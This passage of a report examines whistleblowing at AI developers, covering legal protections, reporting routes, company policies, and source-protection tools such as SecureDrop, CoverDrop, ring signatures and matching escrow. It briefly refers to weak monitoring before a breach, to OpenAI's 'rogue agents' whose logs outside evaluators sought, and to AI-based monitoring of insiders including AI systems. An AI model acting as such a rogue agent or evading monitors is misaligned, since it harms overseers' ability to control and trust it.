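A company normally needs an employee's permission to search their personal phone. California's computer-misuse law, which BofI used against Erhart, forbids taking data from a computer without permission and lets the data's owner sue. California's Labor Code generally bars employers from demanding employees' personal messages, but employers may still request messages they reasonably believe are relevant to a misconduct investigation. A court would therefore ask what the company was investigating, whether it looked at more than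 it needed, and whether an employee who feared dismissal had really consented. Public accounts of the phone checks at OpenAI do not settle these questions.

### One memo, two recipients

Suppose Dana works on catastrophic risks at a large AI developer in California. The company's published framework promises a certain test before every release. A memo to 40 staff shows that the company skipped the test, and each copy is worded slightly differently. On 1 March Dana's lawyer sends Dana's copy in confidence to the state Attorney General. On 22 March, having heard nothing, Dana sends the memo to a reporter, who publishes it in full. The company matches the published wording to Dana's copy.

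The law strongly protects her report to the Attorney General. Breaking the framework violates SB 53, so the trade-secret immunity should apply. She opened the memo as part of her job and copied only that document, which makes it easier to argue that the copying was necessary.

The disclosure to the reporter has almost no legal protection. It falls outside the immunity and both of California's whistleblower laws, and the company can sue her for breach of contract. Her earlier report should still be protected, because the immunity applies to each disclosure separately. But the company may argue that she copied the memo for the press from the start, so reporting a violation was never her sole purpose. The three-week gap, and any message to her lawyer explaining what she wanted, would help her rebut that argument.

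If the company dismisses Dana for talking to the press and never knew about her report, she will probably lose a retaliation case. She has a better chance if the Attorney General had already contacted the company and her manager had guessed who complained before she was dismissed. The company would then have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her for the press disclosure alone. Records of other employees it had dismissed for similar leaks would help the company, and BofI lacked that sort of evidence.

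In the EU, Dana might have been able to go to the press lawfully, but three weeks would usually be too soon. The directive generally gives an authority three months to respond, or six in justified cases, before a whistleblower may go to the press, unless the public is in imminent danger.

Suppose instead that Dana had reported only to the Attorney General, and someone there had passed the memo on. The wording would still match her copy, and the company could dismiss her for a leak she did not make. To explain how her copy got out, she would have to reveal that she had reported the company.

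## Where can an insider take a concern, and what does each route expose?

Dana had strong legal protection for going to the Attorney General but almost none for going to a reporter. Recipients also differ in what they learn about the sender, how much proof they need and what they can do about the danger. The table compares the main routes for an employee in the United States.

| Route | Who learns the reporter's identity | Need for documents | Legal cover | Likely result |
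|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager or executive | The manager, and often others in management | Low; they can check company records | Some, depending on the state and the danger | A quick fix if management agrees |
| Internal hotline | Nobody, unless the content or the device gives it away | Low | As for a manager | A review by company staff |
| Board | Directors and the staff who serve them | Moderate | Some | Directors can overrule executives, but rely on them for information |
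| Regulator | Officials, or nobody if the report is anonymous | Moderate; a precise description may do | Usually the strongest | An investigation, if a law applies |
| Legislator | The legislator and aides | Moderate | Varies between laws | Public questions, hearings, sometimes subpoenas |
| Lawyer | The lawyer | Low | Lawyer's duty of confidentiality; trade-secret immunity for suspected violations | Advice, or a report on the client's behalf |
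| Support organisation | Depends on the service | Low | Little, unless a lawyer is involved | Expert opinions, money, contacts |
| Journalist | The reporter, and often editors | High for specific claims | Almost none | Publicity, sometimes a rapid change of policy |
| Open speech after resigning | Everyone | Low for opinions, high for specific claims | Little; exit agreements matter | Attention to the speaker's views |

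An insider can use several routes, but the order matters. Talking to a lawyer first leaves the other routes open. An employee who has already warned a manager may become the chief suspect if the story later reaches the press.

### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

The two OpenAI employees who reportedly warned about weak monitoring went straight to executives, who had the authority to slow testing. The employees did not need to copy anything because the executives could check the claim in the company's own records, but the executives knew who was warning them. The public learned of the warnings only after the breach, through The New York Times, which the House Democrats cited in their letter. Constantin does not name the employees.

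By this account, the warning reached the right executives, and they prioritized the release schedule. A better hotline would probably not have changed that decision, but a recipient with power over them might have.

Later evidence suggests that the employees' concerns had merit. Constantin reports that OpenAI said in late October that its new monitors, when tested on a replay of the incident, flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. The test may overstate how well the monitors would have worked at the time, because OpenAI already knew about the attack. The internal warnings didn't benefit outsiders either. According to Koch, OpenAI disclosed the breach only after Hugging Face had announced it.

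### What OpenAI promises

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) separates reports of misconduct from concerns about AI safety. Someone who reports misconduct, such as fraud or a deliberate breach of safety rules, can expect a reply within two business days and an update within 30 days. If the allegation is credible, the company opens an investigation.

A safety concern, such as weak monitoring, gets a different review. The compliance team consults experts and may take the concern to senior leaders or to the board's Safety and Security Committee. The review checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. Under the policy, it is not a formal investigation. A warning like the one before the Hugging Face breach could therefore end with the team finding that the right executives had made an informed decision.

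Staff can report either kind of concern anonymously through the Integrity Line, a hotline that the compliance team manages. OpenAI can ask follow-up questions through the line. It says it cannot access metadata that would identify the person reporting, but employees have only the company's word for this, and the content of a report can still reveal who sent it.

OpenAI introduced the line in April 2024, according to its *Raising Concerns Policy* web page. Two months later, the Right to Warn signatories, most of them from OpenAI, were still asking AI companies for a verifiably anonymous channel, which suggests they did not think the line was enough.

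Under OpenAI's policy, staff may go to any outside authority, including Congress, without telling the company first. But the policy lists media leaks as misconduct, along with taking documents outside the company's IT system "unless protected by law". An appendix for EU staff acknowledges that the law there sometimes protects public disclosure.

OpenAI gave a more generous answer in a survey for the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a rating of AI companies by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute. Asked whether it protects staff who go to outsiders such as regulators, journalists and civil-society groups when internal channels fail, OpenAI chose "broadly protected", but its explanatory note mentions only government agencies. Staff would be unwise to rely on the survey answer, because OpenAI would probably apply its policy in a dispute.

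In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI judges that the new version at least partly addresses 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations. AIWI notes that the policy does not commit to the monthly updates and quarterly reports to directors that SB 53 requires, and offers no way to appeal to the board's safety committee. OpenAI may do some of this without having written it down. AIWI also warns that employees may be unable to enforce a company's promises in court, because American employment contracts usually leave employers free to dismiss people.

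### Anthropic, Google and companies with no public policy

Anthropic's published reporting policy covers breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* describes an anonymous channel for reporting such breaches, an emergency alert system, and a general forum for safety suggestions. Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute that a February 2026 revision also lets employees ask informally whether something might be a breach.

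Anthropic has a broader whistleblowing policy but keeps it internal, so outsiders cannot tell how it treats a danger that the framework permits. The company has promised internal and external reviews of whether it follows the public policy. AIWI considers this promising but does not know what the reviews will measure.

Google has a public code of conduct but no full public whistleblowing policy for Google DeepMind. In the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025) survey, Google DeepMind said it covers credible safety concerns even when no specific policy has been broken. In answer to a question that mentioned journalists, it also said it broadly protects staff who take concerns outside the company. These terms are generous, but an employee's lawyer has no public text to check them against.

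Meta keeps its main policy internal too. It is developing a channel that will accept anonymous reports about catastrophic risks, but every report will eventually go to the company's Chief AI Officer, among others. That would be awkward for an employee who objects to one of that officer's decisions.

In the 2025 survey, xAI said its policy covered violations of law and protected outside disclosures only if they were made to regulators. It accepted anonymous reports but specified no technical measures to protect them. The Future of Life Institute found no public whistleblowing policy at xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral, although Alibaba's code of ethics has some rules on reporting and Mistral says it has a formal policy.

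The institute scored all nine companies from 0 to 10 on 29 points. Anthropic averaged 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4 and Meta 4.7, and none of the other five averaged above 1. OpenAI's zero for anonymous two-way reporting looks like a mistake, because the Integrity Line provides it, according to OpenAI's policy. A full score would raise OpenAI's average to about 5.6, level with Anthropic and Google.

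None of the nine received any points for measuring how well its system works, for instance by tracking outcomes and retaliation. Other industries are more open. AIWI's *AI Companies* cites a study of 70 Dutch companies, 54 percent of which published statistics on whistleblowing cases.

### Whether staff know and trust the channels

There is little public evidence on this question. AIWI interviewed current and former employees and contractors of frontier developers, and says that a large share did not know about or understand their company's reporting system. One respondent to its anonymous survey expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation". A former insider said that managers automatically learned which employees had taken whistleblowing training.

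AIWI gives no sample size for the interviews or the survey, so readers can't tell what percentage "a large share" represents. People who talk to a whistleblower support group may trust their employers less than their colleagues do. A company could find out how much its staff trust it by surveying them anonymously. The Future of Life Institute suggests that at least 70 percent of staff should agree they can raise safety concerns without fear, but its records on the nine companies include no such survey.

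AIWI also warns that internal reporting may be riskier than going outside. It cites research by Kohn and colleagues that internal whistleblowers account for more than 90 percent of corporate retaliation cases under federal laws. That figure is of little use for judging risk without the share of whistleblowers who report internally. If 75 percent do, a 90 percent share of the cases means they suffer retaliation at three times the rate of external whistleblowers, but if 95 percent do, they suffer it at only about half the external rate.

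A large share of insiders probably raise a concern inside their organisation first. According to the SEC's 2021 report, which AIWI cites, three-quarters of the people who had received SEC whistleblower awards had first tried to resolve the problem internally.

Internal reports can also do some good. AIWI describes a George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed American companies. Companies with more reports had fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. The reports may have helped them catch problems early, or better-run companies may encourage more reports.

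### Regulators

A regulator that can demand documents may need only a precise description from the insider, such as a memo's title and date, so the insider doesn't have to copy the memo. But a company that receives a request for one particular memo can look for the source by checking who opened it. At Halliburton, the general counsel guessed the source from a notice to keep certain documents.

The European AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, opened an online whistleblower tool in November 2025. People can report suspected breaches of the Act anonymously, in any official EU language. Officials can send questions and updates through the tool's encrypted system without learning who the person is. The tool is less useful for reporting a danger that doesn't involve a breach of the Act.

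OpenAI's policy refers staff to the California Attorney General's hotline for breaches of SB 53 and potentially catastrophic safety issues. From January 2027, SB 53 requires the Attorney General to publish anonymised annual summaries of covered employees' reports. There appear to be no public figures yet on use of the EU tool or on use of the hotline for AI concerns.

### Legislators

A member of Congress can look into a danger that no agency has the power to regulate. The member's aides will usually learn who the insider is, and the insider depends on them to keep that confidential. Legal protection is also uneven, since SB 53 may not cover reports to Congress.

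The House Democrats who wrote to OpenAI could not compel answers, because Republicans controlled the House and its committees' subpoenas. New York City's council could issue its own. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to attend a hearing on 5 October after the office of council speaker Julie Menin warned that they could face subpoenas, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). The council subpoenaed SpaceX's AI unit, which had not responded. It was also considering Menin's proposal to give whistleblowers part of any penalties the city recovers from AI companies.

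### Lawyers and support organisations

AIWI advises insiders to see an independent lawyer before they raise a serious concern, even internally. The lawyer must keep the client's identity secret and can approach an authority without naming the client. The SEC, for example, lets people seeking a reward report anonymously if a lawyer represents them. An employee who confides in the company's lawyers does not get the same protection.

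Some insiders first need to know whether their concern is serious. AIWI's Third Opinion service lets them question independent experts anonymously and without revealing confidential information. The insider and AIWI choose the experts together. A researcher might ask how often a safety test should be repeated after a model receives further training, without mentioning that the employer had skipped one. The expert can explain whether skipping the test would be dangerous but cannot confirm that the employer skipped it. The question also has to be general, because the expert may be able to guess the employer if it describes a technique that only one company uses.

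Psst, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers in the technology industry, lets an insider deposit information in an encrypted "safe" and wait to see whether others report something similar. If five people describe the same skipped test, the company will find it harder to dismiss the story as one employee's grudge, and no single person has to go first. The delay is a drawback if the company plans to release the model next week.

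AIWI's Contact Hub connects insiders with specialist nonprofits and free legal help, and AIWI also offers grants for legal defence. Whistleblower Aid, a nonprofit law firm, represented Frances Haugen, who disclosed internal Facebook documents in 2021. A support organisation that is not a law firm may offer weaker confidentiality, because a court can sometimes order its staff to reveal conversations that a lawyer could keep private.

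### Journalists

A journalist can publish a concern when executives and officials have ignored it. OpenAI dropped its exit terms within days of Piper's report. The journalist usually knows the source's identity and can promise confidentiality, but investigators may still search the journalist's devices, as they did in Natanson's case.

A story based on many people's opinions exposes each of them less. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources, who said the gap between AI's power and human control was widening dangerously fast. But a reporter who wants to publish a specific test result will usually ask for a document or a second source.

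### Speaking openly after resigning

People who resign and speak in their own names give up anonymity, but their employer can no longer fire them. Transformer, an AI news site, published an essay by a Google DeepMind insider who had tried to stop the company's deal with the Pentagon and then quit. The author wrote that the deal made no binding concessions to the employees who had objected.

A former employer can still enforce a contract. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook director who wrote a critical memoir, faces a penalty of $50,000 for each breach of an arbitration order that forbids her to promote the book or disparage Meta, according to the Future of Life Institute. In July 2024, Anthropic publicly gave up non-disparagement clauses in its severance agreements. OpenAI told the institute that it uses such clauses only when they bind both the company and the employee, but that its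 confidentiality clauses can restrict some public statements.

In September 2026, after leaving Anthropic and giving up his equity, Jacob Coxon warned on X that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Solender (2026) reports in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that two current Anthropic employees, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly agreed that AI could cause human extinction. Within days, dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action. According to BNN Bloomberg's *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026), the response was broader than the response to earlier warnings from AI company staff.

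Coxon does not appear to have disclosed any company document. News reports describe his opinions and his accusation that Anthropic and OpenAI were acting irresponsibly, but mention no internal file. His statement carried less legal risk than a leak because an opinion about AI is much less likely than a test result to be a trade secret.

His statement and his colleagues' posts are good evidence that some people at Anthropic sincerely held this fear, but much weaker evidence that it is justified, since other experts disagree. One senior House Democrat told Solender, "I think he's wrong", and said that extreme predictions usually undermine the speaker's credibility.

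Testimony without documents can also describe particular events, such as a meeting where managers decided to skip a test. But if the company denies the account, listeners have to decide whom to believe. A dated memo would be better evidence of what the managers knew and when. A witness who remembers the memo can tell lawmakers what to ask for without taking a copy. Coxon was due to testify at the New York hearing on 5 October, before a council that had already shown it was willing to issue subpoenas.

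## Which technical measures protect a source?

If Dana had sent her memo to the reporter through the most secure system a newsroom can run, the company could not have traced the transfer. But once the newspaper printed the memo, its wording would still have matched her copy. Submission systems hide the connection between a source and a recipient, but they do not remove a fingerprint from a document or an entry from an employer's access log. An insider's safety therefore also depends on how the recipient handles the document and how many colleagues could have known what it says.

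### Marks in the document

The two best-known submission systems treat a file's hidden metadata differently. SecureDrop, which news organisations use to receive documents, lets journalists strip metadata on an offline computer before they share a file, according to 7ASecurity's *SecureDrop Security Audit* (2024). GlobaLeaks, which newsrooms, companies and campaign groups can all use, leaves metadata in place by default because it is part of the original evidence, according to GlobaLeaks' *Threat model*. The *Threat model* advises recipients to give outsiders only a paper copy, so that they don't receive the metadata.

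Neither system is described as detecting variations in wording. A journalist with only one copy of a memo cannot know that "begin" in the fourth paragraph is "start" in another copy. OpenNews' *Protecting Your Sources When Releasing Sensitive Documents*, a checklist prompted by Winner's arrest, advises reporters to look for printer dots, watermarks and unusual spacing or wording, but notes that inspection is never foolproof. Because a paper copy has the same wording as the file, it is safer to keep the page away from anyone who could compare it with the company's records.

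### How recipients handle documents

Newsroom guides disagree about whether to publish original documents in full. *The Perugia Principles for Journalists* (Posetti, Dreyfus and Colvin, 2019) advises reporters to do so "where possible and safe to do so", which lets readers check the story. OpenNews advises publishing only the minimum that the story needs. For a memo from an AI company, the OpenNews advice is safer, because the reporter cannot tell whether every employee received the same version.

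Keeping the original private makes a story less convincing, but a reporter can partly make up for this by confirming the facts elsewhere. If a second employee confirms that the company skipped a test, the article can rely on that person's account, and the company has less reason to assume that the source had the memo. The article can also leave out the memo's exact words and figures, so that people who only heard about the skipped test remain possible sources.

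Asking the company for comment creates another risk. Media Helping Media's *Story leaks and tip-offs* treats contacting the subject before publication as a basic rule of fairness, but a reporter can describe the allegation without sending the document. Posetti and colleagues tell reporters to be careful about who sees documents, though they do not explicitly forbid showing them to the company. The Winner case is a good argument for a stricter rule, because the NSA began its search with the pages that The Intercept had given it. But if the company denies the story, a reporter who cannot produce the page has a weaker reply.

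The court papers do not support the claim by Posetti and colleagues that printer dots appear to have led to Winner's identification. A newsroom that worried only about printer dots might check a page for them and then still give the page to the company.

They also advise reporters to encrypt the material they receive, and to delete it if the source asks and the law allows. Deletion leaves less for investigators to find in a search like the one of Natanson's home, but the reporter then has less evidence if the company sues.

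### Access logs

GlobaLeaks says it cannot protect people whose submission identifies them as the "unique owner or recent viewer" of the information. A source's main defence against being identified from logs is that other people could have supplied the same facts. Newsrooms seldom explain this to sources. *Snitches Get Stitches* (2020) found that newsrooms' web pages for tips mostly describe what makes a good tip and how to send it. None appeared to help people work out their anonymity set (the group of people who could plausibly be the source) or how to enlarge it.

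Posetti and colleagues suggest leaving a gap between the source's contact with the reporter and publication, which can make the source harder to identify. Suppose 60 people opened a report over the past year, but only four of them opened it in the week before a newspaper describes it. An investigator will probably start with those four. If the newspaper waits two months, the source no longer stands out as a recent reader. Waiting helps much less if only six people ever opened the report. It also delays the warning.

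A regulator can conceal its interest in one memo by asking for many. If it demands every safety-test memo from the past year, and 200 people opened at least one of them, the company learns much less about who the source might be than it would from a demand for a single memo that six people opened.

### SecureDrop

SecureDrop limits what the newsroom knows about a source, because investigators can search a journalist's messages or obtain records from phone and e-mail companies. *Designing the next generation of SecureDrop* (2025) gives the reasoning: "If they don't know who you are, they can't reveal who you are". The system works as follows:

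1. The source visits the newsroom's SecureDrop site through Tor, a network of relays that hides where a visitor is connecting from.
2. The site identifies the source by a codename, without asking for a name or e-mail address. The source uses the codename to return and read replies.
3. The server encrypts the submission and records only the date and time of the transfer.
4. A journalist moves the encrypted file to a computer with no internet connection and opens it there.

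According to SecureDrop's *Threat Model*, written for an early version, an attacker who took over the running server could read submissions as they arrived and see codenames as sources logged in. Seizing the server while it was switched off would reveal much less, because its disk holds only encrypted submissions. In 2017 The Intercept reinstalled its SecureDrop system because of a security flaw. *Why We Reinstalled SecureDrop* (The Intercept, 2017) explains that an attacker who had exploited the flaw could have read documents and messages, but could not have learned the sources' IP addresses, which identify their internet connections.

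*The SecureDrop Protocol* (Berra, Linker and colleagues, 2026) proposes an end-to-end encrypted replacement for SecureDrop's existing protocol, so only the source and the journalists could read the messages. The source's device would not need to store anything between visits, and nobody could use the encryption to prove that a particular source wrote a message. The paper analyses the design with mathematical proofs and with software that checks security protocols. The Freedom of the Press Foundation, which develops SecureDrop, planned to start integrating the new protocol in 2026.

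More than 60 major newsrooms use SecureDrop, according to the Tor Project. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *SecureDrop completes sixth security audit* reports that the audit found one medium-severity and two low-severity vulnerabilities, all of which the developers fixed. But such an audit doesn't test the source's own computer, which SecureDrop's developers assume is free of malware. An employer's monitoring software on a work laptop could record a submission before it is sent over Tor.

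Investigators who seize a source's computer may also find traces of Tor, though usually not of the sites visited. If only one of six suspects has used Tor, that person will look more suspicious, much as Winner did because of her e-mails about a podcast.

### GlobaLeaks

How well GlobaLeaks protects whistleblowers depends on how they connect. Someone who uses Tor and gives no name can remain anonymous. An ordinary browser provides what GlobaLeaks calls confidential access, in which the system encrypts the report but others may record the person's IP address. Anyone who monitors the encrypted traffic may also be able to tell whistleblowers from recipients by its pattern. A whistleblower can begin anonymously and give a name later, but cannot then take it back.

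When a company uses GlobaLeaks for its internal hotline, the people who read anonymous reports may work in its audit department, for the same organisation that holds the access logs. Anyone can inspect GlobaLeaks' code, which partly meets the Right to Warn signatories' demand for verifiable anonymity, but employees cannot easily confirm that their company runs the code unchanged.

### CoverDrop

Using a tool that only whistleblowers use suggests that someone is a source. *Express* (2019), a design for contacting journalists secretly, hides which journalist a message is for, but an observer could still see someone send a message through it. *Express* therefore proposes that news websites make ordinary readers' browsers send dummy messages too. *A Secure Submission System for Online Whistleblowing Platforms* (2013) had proposed hiding submissions in the traffic from online advertising.

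The Guardian put this idea into use in April 2025, when it added CoverDrop, a system developed with the University of Cambridge, to its news app. Hugenroth, Cutler and colleagues (2025), in *CoverDrop White Paper*, describe how it works:

1. Every copy of the app sends small encrypted messages after the reader leaves the app, following a random delay that averages about ten minutes. Nearly all of these messages are dummies.
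2. When a source writes to a journalist, the app sends the real message in place of a dummy. Both kinds have the same length, and an observer cannot tell them apart.
3. A server on the Guardian's premises removes an outer layer of encryption, discards the dummies and shuffles the real messages. It publishes them in a batch, adding new dummies so that every batch is the same size.
4. Each journalist's software downloads the whole batch and tries to decrypt every message. It succeeds only with messages meant for that journalist.

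Someone who monitors the source's connection sees the same pattern as for any other reader. CoverDrop also disguises its use on the phone itself, because every copy of the app contains an encrypted file of the same size, whether or not the owner has ever written to a journalist. On phones with a suitable security chip, the source unlocks this file with three random words from a list of 7,776. The chip makes each guess take about a second, so trying all of the roughly 470 billion combinations would take more than 14,000 years.

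This protection can fail if malware records the screen, or if an investigator examines the phone twice and sees that the file has changed. Sources must also trust the Guardian, because someone with the server's keys could work out who had sent real messages. The protection also depends on who normally has the app. If one of six suspects installed it the day after opening a memo, the dummy traffic would not hide the timing.

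CoverDrop carries only text, typically a little over 800 characters per message, so a source has to send documents another way, such as by post or through SecureDrop. At the Guardian, a small team runs SecureDrop and passes messages to and from reporters, which slows replies. Journalists there accept delays more readily for documents than for conversation, so the two systems complement each other.

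The Open Technology Fund, which paid for a security audit of CoverDrop, says the auditors found the system well defended against a broad range of attacks. 7ASecurity spent 44 working days on the audit in early 2024, but the software for journalists was not ready, and the audit did not cover how the Guardian had built CoverDrop into its own apps. The results are therefore better evidence for the security of the underlying system than for the security of the app readers use now.

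### Writing style

None of these systems hides a source's writing style. A single CoverDrop message gives an investigator little text to compare with an employee's e-mails, but a long conversation gives much more. If a lawyer writes the report, the style will be mostly the lawyer's. A language model can also reword a report, though using the employer's own model may leave a record. With either method, facts that only a few people know can still point to the source.

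### Proving employment without giving a name

Guardian journalists told Hugenroth and colleagues that sources seldom remain completely anonymous to the reporter as an investigation continues, because the reporter may need to confirm, for example, that the source works for the company. In *How to Leak a Secret* (2001), Rivest, Shamir and Tauman proposed the ring signature, which lets someone prove they belong to a group without giving their name. Their example was a cabinet member who wants to convince a journalist that a story comes from the cabinet.

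It builds on ordinary digital signatures, for which each person has a secret key and a matching public key. Anyone can use the public key to turn a number x into another number y, but only the holder of the secret key can feasibly turn y back into x. Suppose Eva works in a safety department of 50 people, all of whom have published public keys. She signs a message like this:

1. Eva's software collects all 50 public keys, including her own. She doesn't need her colleagues' permission.
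2. The software calculates a number k from the message. Changing the message would change k.
3. It picks a random starting number v and a random x for each of the other 49 people. It uses their public keys to turn each x into a y.
4. It finds the one value of y for Eva that satisfies the equation C(y₁, y₂, …, y₅₀) = v. The function C starts from v and mixes in the 50 values one by one, scrambling the result with k each time. The calculation must finish at the number where it began, which is why the method is called a ring.
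5. Eva's secret key turns her y back into an x.
6. She sends the journalist the message, the 50 public keys, v and the 50 values of x.

The journalist uses the public keys to turn every x into a y, then checks that the calculation returns to v. Only someone with one of the 50 secret keys could have completed the ring. But Eva's x looks as random as the others, so the signature gives the journalist no better than a 1 in 50 chance of guessing who signed, even with unlimited computing power. The method is fast enough for groups of hundreds.

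Rivest and colleagues write that the whistleblower has "perfect protection" even if a judge forces the journalist to hand over the signed message. This is true only of the signature, because the content of the message can still narrow the list of suspects. Suppose Eva writes that a model passed a safety test on its third attempt. Only 12 of the 50 people attended the meeting about the test, and only 3 of those 12 opened the file that gives the number of attempts. If the company assumes that the source did both, the anonymity set falls from 50 to 3, and the company's estimate of the chance that Eva is the source rises from 2 to 33 percent. Adding a thousand names to the ring would help only if some of those people could also have known about the attempts.

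A second message can also narrow the group. If Eva signs it with a different list, and the content shows that the same person wrote both messages, only people on both lists could have written them.

Ring signatures also require everyone on the list to have a public key that the journalist can link to that person. Many employees have none, or have one that the employer issued and can monitor. *Crypto-Book* (2014) proposed basing these keys on social network accounts. Its Crypto-Drop system lets a source add an anonymous group signature to a document before submitting it through SecureDrop. The signature supports the claim that the document came from somebody in the group, but it does not show that the contents are true.

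### Zero-knowledge proofs of employment

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Newer tools use such proofs to show that somebody works for a company, without needing a public key from every employee. The open-source project ZK Email has developed one approach, which uses the digital signatures that many companies' mail servers add to outgoing messages. Anyone can check these signatures with a key the company publishes.

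An employee can use software to prove that they hold an e-mail with a valid company signature and a sender's address at the company, without revealing the address or the text. The proof must show that the person controls the sender's address, since anyone who has received an e-mail from the company also holds a signed message. It should also show that the e-mail is recent, or a former employee could use an old one to pose as a current employee.

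If 4,000 people have company addresses, the proof alone leaves each of them with a 1 in 4,000 chance of being the source. Proof that the source works in the safety department would be more convincing to a reporter checking a claim about a safety test, but it would narrow the group to, say, 50 people. As with a ring signature, the content of the message could narrow it further. The company's mail system may also record that an employee exported the e-mail on which the proof relies.

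### Reports that stay sealed until another one matches

Some people would report a danger only if they knew a colleague was doing the same. A matching escrow encrypts each report and releases it only when enough others describe the same thing. *Callisto* (Rajan, Qin and colleagues, 2018) presents one designed for survivors of sexual assault and run by a nonprofit of the same name. Rajan explains that a user enters the perpetrator's identity, which only the nonprofit's lawyer can decrypt, and only after another user has named the same person. The lawyer then speaks to each user separately. Psst's encrypted "safe" applies a similar idea to the technology industry.

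Secret sharing can mathematically enforce a rule that reports stay locked until two people make the same allegation. Suppose two employees, Farah and Leo, both report that their company skipped a particular test. The software derives a hidden line, y = 7 + 3x, from the names of the company and the test. The 7 is the key that unlocks the reports. Farah's report comes with one point on the line, (2, 13), and Leo's with another, (5, 22). Infinitely many lines pass through Farah's point, so it does not reveal the key. With both points, the escrow service holding the reports can calculate the slope, (22 − 13) / (5 − 2) = 3, and then the key, 13 − 3 × 2 = 7.

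In practice the numbers would be far larger. The system would also need a secret that the escrow's operator does not hold. Otherwise the operator could guess the company and the test and calculate the line without waiting for a match. Several independent organisations can run an escrow together, so that nobody can open a report early unless most of them cooperate.

Software can match reports that name the same person more easily than reports that describe the same danger. Farah might report a "skipped biology test" and Leo might report the same problem as an "incomplete weapons evaluation". The software would not match their reports unless both had chosen from the same list of categories.

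An escrow also works poorly when few people know about the problem. If five employees know that the company skipped a test, and each independently has a 10 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least two will report it is only about 8 percent. If 40 employees know, the chance is about 92 percent. Reports about a particular safety test could therefore easily stay sealed.

A manager who suspected that an employee had filed a report could submit a matching one as bait. An escrow that put matching users directly in touch would then reveal the employee to the company. Under an arrangement like Callisto's, a lawyer would speak to each of them separately and could check the manager's story before introducing them.

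## Can a company guard its secrets without exposing people who report dangers?

AI developers hold secrets that could do serious harm in the wrong hands, and the records that protect those secrets can also identify someone who reports a danger. If a company stopped keeping the records, its secrets would be exposed. It can keep them but limit who may search them, for what reasons, and what happens to anyone a search identifies.

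### The case for tracing

A model's weights are usually a developer's most valuable secret. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report from RAND, an American research organisation, warns that anyone who stole them could abuse the model almost without restraint. The thief could run it on computers the developer cannot monitor.

Developers count their own staff among possible thieves. OpenAI said in October 2023 that it was investing in "insider threat safeguards" to protect unreleased weights, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. An earlier version of Anthropic's safety policy listed "internal employees" alongside organised criminals and corporate spies. *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes that list and argues that the company probably fell short of its own standard. So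 some of the pressure for stricter security comes from outside critics who think AI companies are too vulnerable to theft.

A company can do a lot to guard model weights without watching what its staff read or write. In 2025 Anthropic described controls that limit how fast data can leave its systems and require two people to authorise some actions. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which is ten million times the size of a 100-kilobyte memo. A speed limit low enough to keep someone from copying the model out would therefore not delay the memo.

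It is harder to protect the techniques and design knowledge that improve AI systems, which a later RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), calls algorithmic insights. According to the report, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance in language models about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A rival that stole a year's worth of progress could train an equally good model with roughly a third of the computing power. The theft might take only a short conversation or a glance at a screen, which limits on outgoing data cannot prevent. The company therefore has to restrict who knows the secret, and it benefits if staff believe it can trace a leak.

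Some safety information is dangerous to disclose. A report that a model failed a biological-weapons safety test might include the questions that drew useful answers from it, and a memo about weak monitoring might show an attacker how to avoid it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives public safety as one reason for redacting the company's published risk reports, alongside legal duties, privacy and intellectual property.

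Logs are a basic defence against all of this. After a break-in, a company can use them to find out what the intruder took and to clear innocent employees. Outside investigators need them too, and keeping fewer records would leave them less to examine. In September 2026, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked OpenAI whether METR and Redwood had received unrestricted access to the logs of its rogue agents for the whole incident.

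### What strong security would mean for a source

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe five levels of protection, each meant to stop a more capable attacker than the last, and leave companies to decide which they need. The experts they consulted overwhelmingly agreed that insiders and human spies are a primary risk.

Level 3 is meant to stop criminal groups and disgruntled employees. It includes watermarking and tracking documents, banning personal devices for AI research, and using software that learns each person's normal behaviour and flags departures from it. Level 4 is meant to stop most operations by leading state-sponsored groups. A company at that level puts a unique mark in each user's or team's copy of critical data, sets canary traps, and keeps access records on media that nobody can overwrite. It also looks for suspicious patterns across building-entry logs, travel, unusual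 meetings and the content of staff communications.

The report's main principle is compartmentalisation, or dividing secrets among small groups. This shrinks the anonymity set, the group of people who could be the source of a leak. If a company cuts the number of people who can read a test result from 200 to 12, each remaining reader's chance of being the source rises from 0.5 percent to about 8 percent, before anyone searches a log or considers other evidence.

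The only measure for whistleblowers, introduced at level 2, is that staff should be able to report security concerns without fear of reprisal. The higher levels keep this measure but don't limit the use of the new surveillance to find someone who reported a danger.

Anthropic plans an "eyes on everything" system for when AI can greatly accelerate research. It would log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for security threats and "concerning behavior by insiders", whether people or AI systems. The policy doesn't define concerning behaviour, so an employee cannot tell whether looking up old safety tests late at night would count.

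The same policy gives staff some protection. Staff who use Anthropic's anonymous channel can choose who receives their reports, and the company shares its unredacted risk reports with all staff with regular clearance. A fact from one of those risk reports could therefore have come from many people, which protects a source better than most promises of confidentiality.

### The company as judge in its own case

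When a leak concerns a company's own conduct, the company controls the evidence, runs the investigation and decides what counts as misconduct. Critics say OpenAI's behaviour after the Hugging Face breach shows why this is a problem.

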